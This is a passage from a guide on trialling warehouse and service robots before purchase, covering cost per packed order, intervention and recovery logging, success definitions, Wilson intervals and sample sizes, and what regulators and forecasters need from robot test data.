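Which robot packs more orders depends on how long the stoppages last. With two-minute stoppages, A would pack 51.8 orders an hour and B 47.4. They would pack the same number if stoppages lasted a little over four minutes, and at 15 minutes A would pack 33 an hour and B 45. If nobody were there overnight to restart them, A would run for an average of 20 minutes before its first failure and B for about four hours. A might therefore be the better choice for a warehouse with an employee standing nearby, but B is the better choice for running unattended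 at night.

*Physical AI: Concepts, Techniques, and Challenges* (Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) recommends comparing robots by their cost per valid output, which is the total cost of equipment, operation, human help, maintenance and spoiled material divided by the number of valid results. Suppose Robot A costs $10 an hour to own, run and maintain, and Robot B costs $12. Staff time costs $30 an hour, and one failure in ten ruins $30 worth of goods.

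| Cost per hour | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|
| Owning, running and maintaining it | $10.00 | $12.00 |
| Staff help | $6.00 | $0.59 |
| Ruined goods | $7.20 | $0.71 |
| Total | $23.20 | $13.30 |
| **Cost per packed order** | **$0.51** | **$0.28** |

Robot B costs more to own, but each packed order costs little more than half as much.

### What to measure

| Measure | Definition | How to collect it |
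|---|---|---|
| Full-task success | Tasks completed correctly, divided by all attempts | Use objects and places the maker has not seen, and count abandoned attempts |
| Output per scheduled hour | Good results, divided by the hours the robot was due to work | Keep the clock running during stoppages and charging |
| Interventions | Times a person helped per scheduled hour, and the minutes they spent | Count remote takeovers, resets and repairs |
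| Recovery time | Time from a fault until somebody confirms the robot is working again | Include waiting time and faults still unresolved at the end |
| Damage | Goods, fixtures and robot parts broken, with their cost | Inspect everything the robot handled |
| Hours between failures | Operating hours, divided by breakdowns that needed a repair | Add records from existing customers |
| Set-up time for a new task | Staff hours and days before the robot passes a trial of the task | Introduce a second task partway through |

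Several of these definitions follow Shanghai AI Laboratory's list of operational measures. Pei proposes a similar minimum record for tests of robot hands, including attempts, operating hours, takeovers per hour, repairs, downtime and recovery. Neither proposal is established practice, but Pei and the laboratory agree that a success rate alone is not enough to judge a working robot.

### Deciding what counts as success

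The buyer should write down what counts as success before the trial starts, because people tend to judge generously after watching a robot nearly finish. A pass-or-fail score can be too coarse, though, since an order might contain the right products but have a crushed corner.

*ArmnetBench v0.1* (2026), a test of seven policies on cheap SO-101 arms, labels an attempt "successful" if the robot achieved the goal cleanly, "suboptimal" if it achieved the goal with a poor finish, and "failure" otherwise. Operators labeled only 89 of 2,518 attempts "suboptimal", but counting those as successes changed the ranking. The ACT policy beat MolmoAct 2 by 19.2% to 18.9% on clean successes, but lost by 21.1% to 21.7% when poor finishes also counted. Both gaps are small enough to be luck. A buyer can avoid arguing over them by reporting both rates and deciding in advance whether a poor finish is acceptable.

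An average over many tasks can also hide the result that matters to the buyer. In the same test, π0.5 had the best overall success rate, 47.6%, but it opened a lamp door in only 23% of attempts, compared with 73% for a diffusion policy that came fourth overall. Buyers should test each job they need the robot to do and report the results separately.

To test unfamiliar objects, the warehouse could pick 20 products from its own shelves and not show them to the robot's maker until the trial begins. It could also move the packing table or use a different aisle. If the robot fails, an expert operator can try the same job by remote control, using the robot's own arms and cameras, as in RoboDojo. This helps show whether the hardware is at fault.

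### Keeping the clock running

Makers and researchers can make a robot look more productive than it is, for example by reporting its speed as an hour divided by the time for a single cycle. *LIBERO-Industry* (2026), a simulated factory benchmark, separates this theoretical rate from the rate of good products. If a part arrives every four seconds, the robot has 900 opportunities an hour, but it may handle far fewer parts correctly.

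Another method is to average the time over successful attempts only. *Bridging Frontier Reasoning and Robot Execution* (2026) does this and also leaves out time spent fixing hardware. The paper notes that its times are therefore not the total time needed to get one success. In the invented purchase, the same method would give Robot A a time of 60 seconds an order, or 60 orders an hour, but it packs only 45.6.

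The length of a run doesn't show how much work a robot did. Neely (2026), in *Automation exception logs (robotics)*, writes that Xiaomi ran two humanoids through an eight-hour factory shift with no reported malfunctions but declined to say how many parts they sorted. Neely is a consultant working from a newsletter, so this is weak evidence about Xiaomi, but a buyer should ask for both run time and output.

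The robot should also work continuously, without anyone tidying the scene before each attempt. In *Habilis-β* (2026), Tommoro Robotics reports that policies can do well in single attempts but get worse quickly when they repeat a job, because objects drift from their usual starting positions and small errors build up. Tommoro therefore ran a humanoid on a logistics job for an hour at a time and counted an intervention whenever the robot exceeded a time limit or an operator had to stop it.

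| Policy on the humanoid | Tasks completed per hour | Average time between interventions | Interventions per hour (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habilis-β | 124 | 137 seconds | 26 |
| π0.5 | 19 | 46 seconds | 78 |

Tommoro's own policy, Habilis-β, did much better than π0.5, but a person still had to step in about every two minutes. In the company's simulation tests, Habilis-β completed nearly five times as many tasks per hour as π0.5 but went only slightly longer between interventions, 39 seconds compared with 31. A buyer who saw only the tasks per hour would have missed how often both policies needed help.

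### Counting human help

A trial should record how long human interventions take, as well as how many there are. *Practice Is Not Free* (2026), a study of robots practising tasks, compared two rules for running the practice. The first needed slightly less robot time per success than the second (50 seconds against 57), but less than a quarter of the human time (2.3 seconds against 10.4). The researchers paused the session clock whenever a person was helping, to make the comparison between the rules fair. A buyer should keep it running, because warehouse orders are also delayed while a person helps the robot.

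Remote help is easy to miss because nobody on site sees it. The buyer can require the maker to log every remote takeover, and can run the trial on the buyer's network to see when outside computers send commands. If the robot's policy runs on a remote server, network traffic alone won't show whether a person is controlling the robot, so the contract should also give the buyer access to the maker's operator logs.

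The reasons for interventions can be as useful as their number. Neely describes an AGIBOT trial in which six humanoids worked a 24-hour shift in a Shanghai convenience store, and four finished. Of the other two, one walked out of the store after it could not get around a full rubbish bin, and the other could not manage the shelf-stocking. Neely advises buyers to ask for a log of such exceptions, showing how often the robot stops, what it does then, and who notices. This is sensible because a robot that stops and calls for help is usually less of a problem than one that wanders off.

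The trial report should also list every stoppage with its recovery time, not just the average. If nine stoppages last two minutes each and a tenth lasts two hours, the average is nearly 14 minutes, which isn't close to any of the actual times. The full list would show the buyer that most stoppages are trivial and that one needs a spare part on site.

### Why ten good steps make a mediocre task

Makers sometimes give a success rate for a single step, such as a grasp. As on the DARPA course, small failure rates add up over a long job. With ten steps at 95% each and independent failures, the chance of completing the job is

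0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

A robot can do much better if it notices its mistakes and tries again. Shanghai AI Laboratory gives a simple formula for this. If a step succeeds with probability p, the robot detects a failure with probability d, and its single recovery attempt works with probability r, the step's overall success rate is

p + (1 − p) × d × r

With p = 0.95, d = 0.9 and r = 0.8, the chance of completing a step is 0.986. A task of ten such steps then succeeds about 87% of the time, up from 60% without recovery. Improving a robot's ability to notice a dropped item may therefore help more than slightly improving its grasp. The formula leaves out the time recovery takes, which is another reason to measure output per hour.

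Real failures are often not independent. A dark corner might cause several steps to fail in the same attempt, so the failures would fall in fewer attempts and more than 60% of jobs would be completed. The result could also be below 60% if the maker measured each step from a tidy starting position, because in practice the earlier steps leave things slightly out of place and make the later ones harder. The buyer can avoid this guesswork by testing the whole job.

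### How many attempts are enough

Ten attempts are too few for most purchases. The Wilson interval, a standard way to express the uncertainty in a success rate, shows why. With s successes in n attempts and p̂ = s/n, its limits are

(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. Across many repeated trials, intervals calculated this way would contain the true rate about 95% of the time. For eight successes in ten, the formula gives

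(0.992 ± 0.314) / 1.384 = 0.49 to 0.94

so the robot's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 49% to 94%. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) gives the same interval in a table of every possible result from ten attempts. More attempts narrow it:

| Result | Success rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 8 of 10 | 80% | 49% to 94% |
| 10 of 10 | 100% | 72% to 100% |
| 80 of 100 | 80% | 71% to 87% |
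| 800 of 1,000 | 80% | 77% to 82% |

*Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, 2026) reviewed 113 papers on learned control of robot hands. Of the 89 that used a real robot, 19 did not report the number of attempts. Among the papers that gave a number per task or condition, the most common was ten and the median was 15. Abuelsamen recommends about 100 attempts to measure a single success rate, which keeps the margin of error within about ten percentage points.

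Comparing two robots with similar success rates takes more attempts. Gao and colleagues calculate that an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 60% and 70% success requires about 356 independent attempts with each policy. Robots A and B would need only a little over 200 attempts each for the same chance, because their failure rates differ by a factor of ten. That is roughly four hours of work per robot. Twenty attempts each would be far too few, since Robot A would have a 36% chance of a perfect score.

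A perfect score has a simple rule of its own. After n attempts without a failure, the true failure rate is probably below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. For the G2's error-free run of 2,283 tasks, this gives

3 / 2,283 ≈ 0.13%

The limit applies only to that task in that setting, because the run included no other factories or objects. To show that Robot B fails less than 0.5% of the time, the warehouse would need about 600 attempts in a row without a failure.

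These calculations all require independent attempts, but attempts often aren't independent. Suppose the warehouse tries 20 products five times each, and the robot always succeeds with 16 of them and always fails with the other four. The robot has succeeded in 80 of 100 attempts, but the warehouse effectively has only 20 independent results. The interval for 16 of 20 is 58% to 92%, much wider than the 71% to 87% for 100 independent attempts. To learn how a robot handles new products, testing more products is better than repeating the same ones. Abuelsamen suggests 20 objects with five attempts each for a first look, and 93 objects for a margin of ten points.

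Reporting only the best results can mislead even when there are many attempts. *SuperSuit* (2026) tested three saved versions of each policy 20 times each per task and reported the best, which it acknowledges raises the published rates. If all three versions had a true success rate of 60%, the best score would average about 69%. A buyer should ask the maker to choose one software version before the trial and use it throughout.

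Alternating the robots within each session also helps, because changes in lighting or staff then affect both. Somebody other than the maker should score the results, ideally from video that doesn't reveal which system is being tested. This is easy when two policies run on the same arms but usually impossible with two different robots.

### Specifications worth keeping

A buyer can still use the specification sheet to decide which robots to try. Shanghai AI Laboratory points out that reach and payload can rule out an unsuitable arm but can't show whether an arm can thread a cap without damaging the vial. Three figures are particularly useful as conditions for entering a trial, if the buyer asks how the maker obtained them.

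| Specification | Minimum to require | What to ask with it |
|---|---|---|
| Payload | The heaviest item plus the end effector, at the furthest working reach | How long and how often can the arm hold it before a motor overheats? |
| Runtime | A full shift, or the time between planned charges | What was the robot doing during the test, and how long does charging take? |
| Rated life | The time until planned maintenance | What load did the maker use, what counted as a failure, and what does a replacement cost? |

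Charging can matter more than small differences in speed. If Robot B ran for three hours and then charged for one, its 46.8 orders per working hour would become about 35 per scheduled hour. A spare battery that staff could swap in a minute would recover nearly all the loss.

The buyer should also compare the hand's rated life with the planned workload. At 47 orders an hour, four grasps per order and 16 hours a day, a hand rated for 300,000 cycles would reach its rating in about 100 days. A week-long trial can't show whether a hand will last that long, so the buyer needs test data, other customers' repair records or a warranty that covers the number of grasps.

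Breakdowns are hard to measure in a short trial for the same reason. If breakdowns occur at a constant rate, a 112-hour trial without one shows only that the average time between them is probably more than 37 hours. Pei suggests that a robot for a commercial kitchen should run for hundreds of hours between failures. Showing an average of at least 300 hours would take about 900 hours without a breakdown.

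Pei's other suggested targets for the kitchen robot include a success rate above 95%, at most about one human takeover per hour at peak times, and a cycle time no more than 1.2 to 1.5 times a skilled worker's. These are illustrative, and a buyer should adjust them to the job. At Robot A's speed, with a five-minute stoppage for each failure, keeping takeovers to one an hour would require a success rate of about 98%. A buyer who set only the 95% target could therefore end up with a robot that needed help more than twice as often as planned.

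### What regulators and forecasters need

A regulator mostly cares about rare events that could hurt someone. A warehouse can tolerate a robot that drops one box in 20, but a regulator needs to know how hard the robot can strike or pinch a person and how often it does. Mass, speed and force are more useful for assessing this danger than for predicting whether a robot can pack an order.

A single force limit may be too simple. Pei cites research on impacts to the deltoid, the muscle over the shoulder, in which the threshold was about 168 N for a wedge and 272 N for a cylinder. A fingertip or a held tool may therefore be dangerous at a force that would be acceptable from a padded arm. Pei found no standard that covers the pinching and crushing hazards specific to multi-fingered hands.

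A buyer's trial is too short to measure rare harm. To show with 95% confidence that a robot causes fewer than one serious injury per 10,000 hours, testers would need about 30,000 hours of operation without a serious injury. That is more than three years for a single robot running day and night, or 300 hours for each of 100 robots. A regulator therefore needs incident reports from the whole fleet, along with operating hours and software versions. Hours logged before a major software update are weaker evidence about the new version.

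A forecaster needs results that can be compared over time. Two buyers' trials will use different products and rules, so an increase from 60% to 80% between them may only mean that the second job was easier. A fixed public test is more useful to a forecaster, provided that its organisers also record speed and human help. *Nebius Build Berlin* (2026), an event page for a real-robot leaderboard called PhAIL, gives a possible starting point. In April, the best of four open-source policies picked and placed objects at 5% of human throughput, with about four minutes between human assists. If the organisers repeat the same test and throughput rises but the time between assists does not, that would suggest that robots were getting faster but still needed somebody nearby.

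Forecasters also have to decide what level of performance would change what people buy. Rivière and Denain suggest that a robot able to fold laundry and clean with more than 90% reliability could open a large consumer market even at about $20,000. They judge tasks by reliability, speed, cost and transfer to new settings, then place each in one of five stages, from early research to production deployment. The stages depend partly on judgement, but they are more relevant to forecasting adoption than joint counts are.

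### The cost of a trial, and what makers may object to

Trials cost money, especially when people have to reset the scene. Abuelsamen estimates that comparing two policies on three tasks, with both familiar and unfamiliar objects, would take 942 attempts, or about 16 hours at one minute each. The 16 hours exclude repairs and scoring, and nobody has yet run the full protocol. A warehouse with one task and two robots could use fewer attempts.

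Staff don't have to work for all of that time. In *ArmnetBench v0.1*, one operator supervised three set-ups at once and spent an estimated ten seconds per attempt on resetting and scoring. The set-ups cost about $360 to $480 each. The objects were small, though, and messing up a bedroom again after every attempt would take much longer.

Preparing a trial can take more time than running it. *Models Matter* (2026) describes an experiment that scheduled 22 robots to make 35,200 attempts in three days of running time. The researchers needed about 767 hours to prepare it, after spending about 1,890 hours setting up the robots and software. A buyer can reduce preparation time by using real work as the trial, because the orders, boxes and staff are already there.

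Statistical methods can shorten a trial too. Gao and colleagues describe a test that lets researchers stop early once the result is clear, reducing the number of attempts by up to 32%. Without such a test, stopping whenever the results look favourable would make them unreliable. Giving partial credit can save more attempts. Abuelsamen cites a case in which a difference that took 80 pass-or-fail attempts to establish took only 18 with graded scores. Graded scores help find the better of two robots, but a buyer still needs the success rate to know whether the better one is good enough.

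For the invented warehouse, a trial would be easy to justify. Robot B saves about $10 an hour, or $20,000 over a 2,000-hour working year, and about 200 attempts with each robot would probably be enough to show that B is more reliable. Someone buying a single cheap robot for occasional use might reasonably settle for a short trial and the right to return it.

Makers may object that testing a robot on products it has never seen is unfair, since they would normally train it for each customer. This is a good argument when the products rarely change. The buyer could let the maker train the robot on half of the products, record how long that takes, and compare the success rates on the two halves.

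They may also object that the results will soon be out of date. That is often true, as the rapid rise in RoboDojo scores shows, but an update can also make a robot worse at a particular job. The buyer can repeat a smaller set of about 50 attempts after each update, which would reveal a large drop in performance but probably miss a small one.

A maker may be reluctant to share its failure logs in case competitors see them. A confidentiality agreement should resolve this, because the buyer needs the counts and causes of failures but not the policy's code or weights. If the maker still refuses, the buyer could offer to pay per correctly packed order, with a deduction for staff time. The maker would then bear most of the cost of poor performance, so accepting those terms would be some evidence of how reliable it believes the robot is.
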